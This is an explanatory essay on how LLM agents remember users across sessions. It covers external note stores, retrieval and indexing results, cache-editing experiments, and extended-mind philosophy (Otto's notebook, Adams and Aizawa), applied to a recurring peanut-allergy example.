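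Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using evidence, because when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. But they tested this with a separate embedding search, which only had to find the session containing the fact. The system that answered wrongly may never have saved the fact, or its own search may have missed it, so the model may not have had the fact in its context window. The 25 of 55 cases in Mishra and Mishra's study are more direct evidence, because the retrieved text contained the value.

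Other tests also show that storing more isn't enough. *UTILMEM* (2026) found a consistent gap between finding stored evidence and using it when an answer had to combine details scattered over a long history. However, *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) found that changing the search method altered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on 1,540 questions about long conversations, compared with 3 to 8 points for changing how the system wrote its notes. Storing raw passages worked as well as or better than methods that needed more computation.

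That last result seems to conflict with the success of rewritten notes in Mishra and Mishra's test, but the kind of question may explain the difference. Raw passages are a good record of one-time events, but when a fact changes, someone has to replace the old version or at least mark it as outdated.

No method can retrieve something that never reached the store, which is why retrieval systems did so badly at Hangman.

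### What an index adds

A context window limits how much a model can read at once, so a large store is only useful if the model can find the right part of it quickly. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats the window as a page and the store as *N* such pages. A model that knows nothing about how the pages are arranged may have to read all *N* to find one item. If the item is equally likely to be on any page, the model reads (*N* + 1)/2 pages on average.

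Now suppose the store has an index arranged as a tree. Each index page directs the reader to one of *b* further pages, so each reading divides the remaining possibilities by *b*. Finding the item takes at most

⌈log_b *N*⌉ + 1

readings, where the brackets mean rounding up and the last reading is the page itself. If each index page has 100 entries, the model can find one page among a million in four readings, compared with an average of about 500,000 without an index.

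The difference accumulates when an agent adds a page of notes at every step and then looks something up. Over *T* steps, total reads grow roughly as *T*² without an index and as *T* log *T* with one. An agent that starts with an empty store and runs for 1,000 steps needs about 250,000 reads on average without the index and at most 3,000 with it.

The mathematics is the same as for ordinary databases, which have used such trees since the 1970s. The theorem assumes that someone has already built a correct index and updates it with little work, that the keys have a definite order, and that the reader follows the entries correctly. It also makes its comparison with an agent that has no search at all. A harness can scan a large folder for the word "peanut" in a fraction of a second without the model reading a page, so the theorem doesn't show that a store needs an index for the model to read.

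Mainen tested whether models would follow an index by asking GPT-4o mini to find the value for a given key in a store with ten items per page. With 500 meaningless items, the model read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. With 2,000 items, the median lookup used 914,000 tokens without the index and about 6,000 with it. Scrambling the page numbers in the index lowered accuracy on 500 items to 58%, compared with 94% without an index. This is good evidence that the model was following the index and that a wrong index can be worse than none.

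A better model partly made up for the lack of an index. When the 500 items were in order, GPT-5.4 repeatedly halved the range and found the right page in a median of five readings, while GPT-4o mini needed 21. With an index, both models needed only one reading.

### When the model already has an answer

Mainen then replaced the meaningless items with one-sentence encyclopedia facts about English words, which GPT-4o mini would have seen in training. The index now had two levels, the first listing sections and the second listing the pages in each section. Accuracy was 90% with up to 100 items, 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 items, the model reached its limit of 100,000 tokens, and in most trials it never opened a page of data. It kept producing plausible facts instead of looking them up.

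Mainen attributes this to competition between the weights and the store. When the subject is familiar, the model can generate an answer before it finishes following the index. The two-level index itself was not faulty, since accuracy was 95% with 200 meaningless items.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation either. With a one-level index, the same model got 100% of the encyclopedia questions right at 200 items and 90% at 500. The failure occurred only with both familiar content and an extra step in the lookup. The explanation is inferred from behaviour, as nobody looked inside the network. The repeat with GPT-5.4 used only meaningless items, so a current model might not fail this way.

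Mainen recommends using language models to build an index, because understanding the content helps with that task, and ordinary software to look things up in it. Automatic retrieval already works somewhat like this, since the harness puts a note in the context window whether or not the model would have looked for it. The model must still give the note priority over what it learned in training.

A saved note about an allergy is an easy case, because the weights contain nothing about this particular user that could contradict it. A conflict is more likely if the note reads "My satay sauce is made with sunflower seeds", because training has strongly associated satay with peanuts. The user can also contradict the store. Long and colleagues found that some systems declined to answer almost every question about facts nobody had mentioned, but rarely answered correctly when a question contained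 a false premise.

### Whether models will go on needing stores

In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents have become more reliable largely by moving work out of the model. Developers first tried to improve the weights, then the text in the context window, and now they increasingly work on the harness, which includes files, tools and checks. These stages build on one another, so the weights still matter.

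The argument draws on the psychologist Donald Norman's account of tools for thinking. A shopping list makes the shopper's task easier without improving their memory, because recognising an item on the page is easier than recalling it. Similarly, an agent adding a feature to a large program can read the project's conventions in a file, follow a written procedure for testing, and rely on the harness to check the result. These aids make the task easier even if the model is unchanged.

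The experiments on memory partly support this view. Without changes to their weights, agents went from completing none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions to completing most of them when the harness supplied a suitable record. But the comparison with recall doesn't quite fit the peanut allergy, because the weights never contained Monday's remark. The note supplies missing information instead of making a difficult recall easier. GPT-5.4's success with ordered pages also shows that a better model can do without some of the help that a weaker one needs.

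Some people instead expect longer context windows to make saved notes unnecessary, because the harness could supply everything the user has ever said. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, which used short histories, full transcripts did best when facts had changed. They were also the most expensive option, and the best method in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar.

Gemini 3 Flash, which read the whole history in Long and colleagues' test, became less accurate as the history grew, falling from 52.3% early on to 32.6% near the end. HippoRAG-v2 ended at 36.5%, even though it used the older and weaker GPT-4o mini to write its answers. Newer models may use long inputs better, but some histories will still not fit in the context window. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos often exceed a window of a million tokens "by orders of magnitude", so Google retrieves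 only the parts that seem relevant.

Even with an unlimited context window, a system would have to keep Monday's transcript on disk to use it on Friday. A long enough window would remove the need to choose which parts of the transcript to supply, and so prevent errors in that choice.

Continued training could store a user's allergy in the weights, but each user would need a separate set of changes. Han and colleagues add that updating such a memory may require another round of editing or training. If the user's doctor later rules out the allergy, correcting a saved note takes one edit.

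Training may be more useful for teaching models to use external stores well, such as checking for allergies before suggesting a recipe or preferring the more recent of two notes. Every user needs the same skill, so it can be trained into the shared weights, while facts about each person stay in files.

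## Model, system or environment: what changes when the boundary moves

Two people can agree about every file and computation and still disagree about whether an assistant remembers a peanut allergy, because they count different parts as the assistant. For example, a user mentions the allergy in a chat on Monday, and the harness saves the note "The user is allergic to peanuts". On Friday, the user opens a new chat and asks for a noodle recipe. The harness puts the note in the context window, and the model writes a recipe with sesame paste.

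For this comparison, a system remembers the allergy if something inside it has carried the information since Monday and the information affects Friday's recipe.

### The peanut allergy under four boundaries

| What counts as the system | Does it remember the allergy? | What counts as input on Friday | What deletion inside the system would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | Everything in the context window, including the note | General knowledge, but nothing about this user |
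| The weights, transcript and cache | Not in a new chat, but yes if the user continues Monday's | The request and the note | Monday's message, if it is there, and everything computed from it |
| All of these with the external store and the harness | Yes | The request | The note, and any old chat that the harness can search |
| All of these with the user | Yes, in more than one place | News from outside, such as a doctor's letter | The files, but not what the user knows |

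If the boundary encloses only the weights, the note is input, like the request. Erasing the weights would destroy the knowledge that satay sauce contains peanuts, but another model could still read the note. A company that says its model does not learn from chats may be drawing the boundary here, and the statement can be true even if its servers hold a file about the user's health.

Including the transcript and the cache within the boundary changes the answer only if the user goes back to Monday's chat. In a new chat, the information about the allergy comes from outside the boundary, when the harness inserts the saved note. The transcript then contains the note, so the model would still avoid peanuts later in that chat even if the saved copy were deleted on Friday afternoon.

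If the boundary includes the store and the harness, the system has kept a record of the allergy all week. The harness has to be included because a note can't affect the recipe unless a program reads it. This is the useful boundary when someone asks a company to forget something, because the company controls everything inside it.

The widest boundary includes the user. If the user writes "no peanuts, as always", the recipe will probably be safe even after the company has deleted every file. This boundary is useful for judging whether the user is likely to get a dangerous recipe, but not for checking whether the company has deleted its data, because the user and the software together would still retain the allergy information either way.

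Philosophers who discuss such combinations usually put the person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", then proposes the reverse, with the machine at the centre, and calls it "human-extended machine cognition". A user who has to repeat the allergy in every new chat fits that name fairly well, because the user then serves as the assistant's notebook.

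The four answers are compatible. Let *W* stand for the weights, *T* for any earlier transcript, *N* for the note and *M* for Friday's request. The harness, *h*, combines the last three into one context, and the probability of a recipe *R* is

P(*R* | *W*, *h*(*T*, *N*, *M*))

Moving the boundary changes which of these we call the system's state and which we call its input, as it did for Ashby's two observers, but it doesn't change the probability.

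### Changing one part at a time

An experimenter can therefore measure what each part contributes without first deciding where the system ends. To test the note, the experimenter replaces *N* with a different note, *N*′, and keeps everything else the same:

effect = P(peanuts | *W*, *h*(*T*, *N*′, *M*)) − P(peanuts | *W*, *h*(*T*, *N*, *M*))

Someone who considers the note part of the assistant will measure the same difference as someone who considers it input. The request should be for a dish that normally contains peanuts, such as satay noodles. Given how the parts work, these are the results to expect:

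| What the experimenter changes | Expected recipe | What that result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the note | Peanuts | The recipe depended on the note |
| Replaces "peanuts" with "sesame" in the note | Peanuts, but no sesame | The note determines which food the model avoids |
| Copies the note into another user's store | No peanuts for that user | With the same weights, the note is enough |
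| Keeps the note but uses another company's model | No peanuts | The fact about this user was not in the first model's weights |
| Deletes the cache but keeps the text | No peanuts, after a short delay | The server can rebuild the cache from the text |
| Deletes the note, and the user repeats the allergy | No peanuts | The user is a second source |

Each test needs more than one recipe because sampling is random. Suppose a model with no note puts peanuts in one noodle recipe out of five. A single recipe without peanuts would mean little, but 20 such recipes in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Deleting one source can also leave the recipe unchanged because there is a second, as in the last row of the table.

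In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) ran a removal test on four OpenAI models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5. A user planning a trip stated five constraints early in the conversation and later asked for a list of them. The harness gave the model only the last four messages, which no longer included the constraints. Without a store, the models listed none of the five in any of 20 runs. Telling the models that they could see only recent messages did not help, and neither did using a larger model.

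When the models had tools for saving and recalling notes, they listed between 3.6 and 4.8 constraints on average. The recall tool returned at most eight notes, and in all 20 runs the reply contained exactly the constraints in those notes, leaving out any that were stored but not returned. The information therefore passed from the store, through the context window, to the answer.

Khan and Lipizzi also tested a version that had no store but required the model to restate every constraint at the end of each reply. The model listed all five constraints in every run. Here the transcript held the facts, because each reply repeated them before the previous copy left the model's context.

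Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, edited part of a model's cache without changing the text. They used a conversation that had gradually led Qwen3 32B to describe itself as conscious. In 16 of the model's layers, they shifted the cached keys and values of its earlier replies towards those of an ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a language model with the edited one.

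The experiment used a single conversation, but the difference was complete. An ordinary server computes the cache from the text, so it would not produce such a mismatch. When the cache and the text differ, the cache can change the reply. The experiments that removed reasoning text but kept its cache entries also suggested this.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar boundary around people. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) claims that objects outside the body can be part of someone's mind. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a block just to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 to imagine the turn. If the same process took place in the head, people would readily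 call it part of thinking, so Clark and Chalmers argue that it should count as thinking on the screen too. This is known as the parity principle.

In Clark and Chalmers's main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address from memory and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her.

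Clark and Chalmers then imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written 51st Street in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. This is a swap test in which the brain stays fixed and the record changes, as when two users share a model's weights but have different notes. They conclude that the two Ottos have different beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of what a person can look up as part of the mind. They consider three features of Otto's notebook crucial. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get the information directly and easily, and he automatically endorses whatever he finds. They also mention that Otto consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, but doubt that this is necessary.

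A transcript easily meets the three main conditions. It is in the context window on every forward pass, attention can access it directly, and the model usually continues from it even if a developer has inserted a reply the model did not generate. A saved note meets them less reliably. A search may fail to find it, and Mishra and Mishra found that the model may not act on it even when the search succeeds. It is also doubtful that a note meets the optional condition of past acceptance when a background process writes it after a chat has ended, because the model that took part in the chat never processed it.

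Clark and Chalmers discuss the objection that a real mind should be portable, meaning that a person can take it anywhere. The corresponding view for a language model would count only what is in the downloaded weights, which hold knowledge of satay sauce but not of the allergy. They reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. If people could plug extra short-term memory into their brains, it would be part of their thinking while it was plugged in.

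Critics can also object that Otto merely perceives his notebook, as he might a street sign. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind. The distinction between perceiving and remembering is even harder to apply to a language model, since the network receives both the saved note and the new request as tokens in a single list.

It makes more sense to compare Otto with a running model that already has a request in its context window than with the weights alone. Without his notebook, Otto still wants to see the exhibition and can ask someone the way, but weights do nothing without a context.

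### Being coupled and being a part

Adams and Aizawa make the best-known objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a process because it is closely connected to that process. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle without being part of it. Likewise, a rock that someone always carried and trusted completely would not become part of that person's memory.

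This limits what removal tests can prove. Clark and Chalmers point out that taking away an external resource lowers a person's competence, just as losing part of the brain would. Adams and Aizawa can accept this and still deny that the resource is part of the mind, because cutting a nerve also stops the muscle, and the nerve isn't part of the muscle. Deleting the note can show that the recipe depended on it, but not whether the note belonged to the model, however many more recipes are tested.

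Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognitive states must involve content that does not derive from social convention. The word "peanut" in a notebook means peanuts because English speakers use it that way, but what a pattern of firing neurons means doesn't depend on any such agreement. They also argue that brains and tools such as DVD players process information by different principles, so a science of cognition has no good reason to group them together.

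Applied to a language model, the requirement about content would exclude the text of the note, but its implications for the network are less clear. No convention fixes what a pattern of activations represents, so researchers have to discover it by experiment, much as they do with neurons. However, part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence that brain states don't get their content by convention is that nobody can pick out the right state and assign it a meaning. Engineers can do something close to that in a network when they edit the weights to change a fact.

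The reversal curse, a weakness described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, also gives some support for treating different stores as different kinds of process. A model trained on sentences that name a celebrity's parent may name the parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. If both facts are in the context window, the model can reverse them easily. The same fact can therefore support different answers depending on whether it is in the weights or the context window, even though both count as memory on a broad definition.

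Clark has replied to these objections several times. Adams and Aizawa quote the suggestion that a single theory of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both Otto's notebook and his brain, and that nobody should rule this out without empirical research. They answer that the possibility of such a theory is not evidence for it. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark argues that their criticisms fail and that their own positive account casts doubt on extended minds only if combined with further, implausible claims. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, another defence, holds that Otto's and Inga's beliefs have the same content but different "vehicles", Otto's being paper and Inga's biological.

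Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, identifies a problem with arguments from parity that helps explain why neither side has won. If two things only need to play roughly the same role, far too much will count as part of the mind. If they must match in more detail, the two sides need to agree on how much detail, which parity alone does not determine, and they don't agree. In a broad description, the saved note and the knowledge about satay sauce both store information that affects the recipe. In a more detailed one, the note is a line of text that a user can delete, while the knowledge may be spread over many layers.

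Adams and Aizawa are right that a system's dependence on something does not prove that the thing is part of the system, and Clark and Chalmers are right that a record's location is not, by itself, a good reason to deny that it is memory. Neither point changes what an engineer would expect to happen after deleting the note.

### Who looks up the note

Clark has since helped apply the argument to a language model. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a system called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an application finds either the 20 closest paragraphs or the five closest sections. It adds them to the question and sends everything to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model whose weights they did not change.

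Smart and colleagues discuss two reasons to doubt that the database is part of an extended model. The first is that GPT-3.5 had already learned some of Clark's work in training. When they turned off the search and asked the model to impersonate Clark, it still gave reasonable answers to some questions, though it did not connect one well-known puzzle to Clark's work on prediction in the brain. They don't think this overlap rules out the database. Inga could use a notebook too, and on days when she relied on it, her biological memory of the address would make no difference to the notebook's role. The overlap matters only if the model doesn't use what the search returns.

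The paper gives more weight to the objection that the application performs the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas GPT-3.5 receives the passages. The application also receives the question, calls the model and displays the answer, so it would be just as reasonable to call the model part of the application's extended process as to call the application part of the model's. The paper concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended model, although its authors disagree, according to a footnote, about how much this objection matters. The objection doesn't apply to agents that decide for themselves when to search.

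By this standard, notes that a model requests through a memory tool count more clearly as its own memory than notes that its harness inserts automatically. But memory that depends on a request may be less reliable, since the model can skip the lookup and answer from its weights, as in Mainen's experiments. The objection also depends on treating the model as the one that remembers. If the boundary includes the harness, the system looks up its own note in both designs.

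Clark's *Nature Communications* article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) returns the focus to people. It argues that humans naturally build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that this should change how people see both the threats and the promise of AI. On this view, the assistant's notes might be part of the user's memory. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could store a customer's beliefs about which meals they like best. An assistant that keeps a user's food preferences could do the same, provided that the user relies on it, trusts it and can easily retrieve the information. The user in the noodle recipe example doesn't need the assistant to remember the allergy, but might need it to recall which brand of sauce was safe.

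### Lookup speed as a boundary

Khan and Lipizzi propose a more measurable test, in which being constantly and directly available means responding within a time limit. A store in the same computer process as the agent responds in about 100 microseconds, while one reached over a network may take 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. They argue that the fast store can be part of the agent's working memory, but the slow one is an external service.

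Suppose a reasoning step takes time *r*, a lookup takes time *c*, and lookups may use at most a share *β* of the total time. The number of lookups that the agent can afford per step is

*f* = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × (*r* / *c*)

A store needs a value of at least one for the agent to consult it at every step. With *β* at 10% and steps of one second, Khan and Lipizzi's measurements give:

| Where the parts run | Time per lookup | Affordable lookups per step |
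|---|---|---|
| Store and embedding network both in the agent's process | 0.117 milliseconds | 953 |
| Store in the process, embedding network elsewhere | 202 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| Store and embedding network both elsewhere | 312 milliseconds | 0.36 |

Khan and Lipizzi count a store as working memory only if it is fast enough and the software makes the agent consult it and act on what it finds. In the trip-planning test, the store was fast enough, but it didn't qualify because the agents read it only once per conversation.

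To test whether the memory store's speed affects agents' behaviour, two small GPT-5 models were given 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones in other words. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked the store for an earlier match. The checks for each turn of six alerts had a combined time limit of 100 milliseconds. With the fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. They repeated about 1.5 when each lookup was delayed by an extra 15 milliseconds, and 7.2 when the added delay was 110 milliseconds.

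The slow store held the same records and would have given the same answers. A single lookup would have exceeded the time limit, so the code skipped the check and the agents repeated work. This is good evidence that delay matters under a fixed limit, but the designer chose the limit. A limit of about 700 milliseconds per turn would have allowed all six checks.

The criterion therefore makes the boundary depend on engineering. By the formula, a store that takes 110 milliseconds is fast enough if a reasoning step lasts at least 0.99 seconds. If the provider makes the model twice as fast, the store no longer qualifies, although its contents and the agent's use of them are unchanged. Moving the store to a nearer computer could make it qualify again. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence, arguing that working memory has always been relative to the pace of thought and that a slow store could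 be working memory for a slow enough thinker.

That is a reasonable definition of working memory, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant remembers the allergy. The assistant needs only one lookup at the start of Friday's chat, and the recipe will be the same whether that lookup takes 100 microseconds or 110 milliseconds. Khan and Lipizzi classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory because looking something up takes seconds, and a note that the harness reads once per chat would also count as long-term memory.

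Clark and Chalmers also considered slow access, imagining a friend of Inga's called Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They say that Lucy still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, unless recalling it becomes a real struggle. In Tetris, the external button is faster than the imagination, so speed doesn't consistently separate inside from outside. Khan and Lipizzi also concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed can prove that a store is part of a mind, and claim only that the store can do the same job.

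### Model or system as the unit of analysis

Researchers who test language models have to choose a boundary. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an ability missing from the model alone may appear when a developer adds a harness. In one example, models failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until the software added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The book also describes how an agent can keep a map of its surroundings in a file instead of in its activations. The map is then part of the system, and anyone with access can inspect it.

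Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, argues that studying the model by itself makes sense for finding out what training on next-token prediction can produce. Many commercial products have had further training and can use a search engine or run code, so we may learn little about the model from testing such a product.

In Khan and Lipizzi's tests with the shortened view of the conversation, GPT-5-nano scored 0 out of 5 without notes and 4.8 with them, so reporting either number simply as the model's memory would be misleading. With notes, GPT-5-nano, the smallest model tested, scored higher than GPT-5.5, which averaged 4.0, although five runs per model are too few to establish a ranking. The difference came from which notes the agents had saved and which ones the tool returned.

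Evidence about a model doesn't automatically apply to an agent built on it, or vice versa. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists studies of the internal workings of bare models for several abilities, but hardly any of agents during an interaction. Finding a fact in a model's activations doesn't show that an agent will use that fact when a saved note contradicts it. If an agent succeeds by using a note about the user, that isn't evidence that the weights have learned anything about the user.

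### Whose memory it is

A user might still want to know who remembered the allergy. Philosophers have proposed several answers to the question of what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and these differ on whether Monday's partner is still there on Friday:

| The conversational partner is | Is it the same partner in Friday's new chat? | Whose memory is the note? |
|---|---|---|
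| The model, defined by its design and weights | Yes, and so is every other user's partner | A record that the partner reads but does not contain |
| A physical instance, meaning particular hardware running the model | Only if the same hardware handles both chats | The note may come from a chat that other hardware handled |
| A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation | No | A message from an earlier partner |
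| A thread, meaning successive instances that take over the same conversation | Probably not, unless the note is enough to continue the thread | The thread's own, if the note continues it |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers now favours the view that a user's conversational partner is a virtual entity bound to a "conversation-based" thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons for rejecting the model and the physical hardware as alternatives. The model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. As for hardware, a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may serve many users at once.

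A thread can survive a change of model. Say a user mentions an allergy on Monday, the provider replaces the model on Wednesday, and the user continues the chat on Friday. On Chalmers's account, the user is still talking to the same partner, and it remembers the allergy. Beckmann and Butlin think the user has a new partner, because the new model can't use the old key-value cache and has to compute its own from the transcript.

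When Claude was asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that activity influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after "His hunger", the first words of the second line, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with a different rhyme. Similarly, an allergy stated in the transcript would be more likely to carry over to the new model than an unwritten plan for the rest of a recipe.

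Beckmann and Butlin use the cache to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting conversation partner an illusion. In Birch's view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 64,000 attention links connect the 101st token to the previous 100 and carry far more than the transcript could preserve.

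That is true of the computation, but the same model can rebuild the cache from the full text, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, so the links hold no information about the past that the text lacks. They add the model's interpretation of the text, in a form that later passes can use. Whether that makes a lasting partner depends on what someone thinks a partner needs, and Birch could accept every fact about the cache without changing his answer.

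Beckmann and Butlin also consider drawing the boundary around a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. On one version, the user gets a new conversation partner when the model switches personas. The new partner would know about the allergy even though the user had told only its predecessor, because the transcript and cache cover the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as a real drawback of the view. On another version, the partner is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona in every conversation. The same partner would then talk to users with and without allergies, and could tell them apart only by their transcripts and notes.

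These accounts predict the same recipe, but the choice between them could matter for two things Beckmann and Butlin mention, the welfare of AI systems, if any of them have interests, and responsibility for what they do. If an assistant promised on Monday never to suggest peanuts and suggested them on Friday in the same chat, then on the thread view the same partner made the promise and broke it. On the virtual-instance view, if the model had changed in between, Friday's partner had never promised anything. The company that runs the assistant could be responsible in either case.

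Ordinary users may not have any of these entities in mind. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that choosing between them requires more knowledge of how companies run their models than most users are likely to have. It treats this as evidence that people who say "this sounds like Claude" are not referring to a technical level. Someone who says "Claude remembered my allergy" may likewise mean only that Claude gave them a recipe without peanuts and they didn't need to ask.
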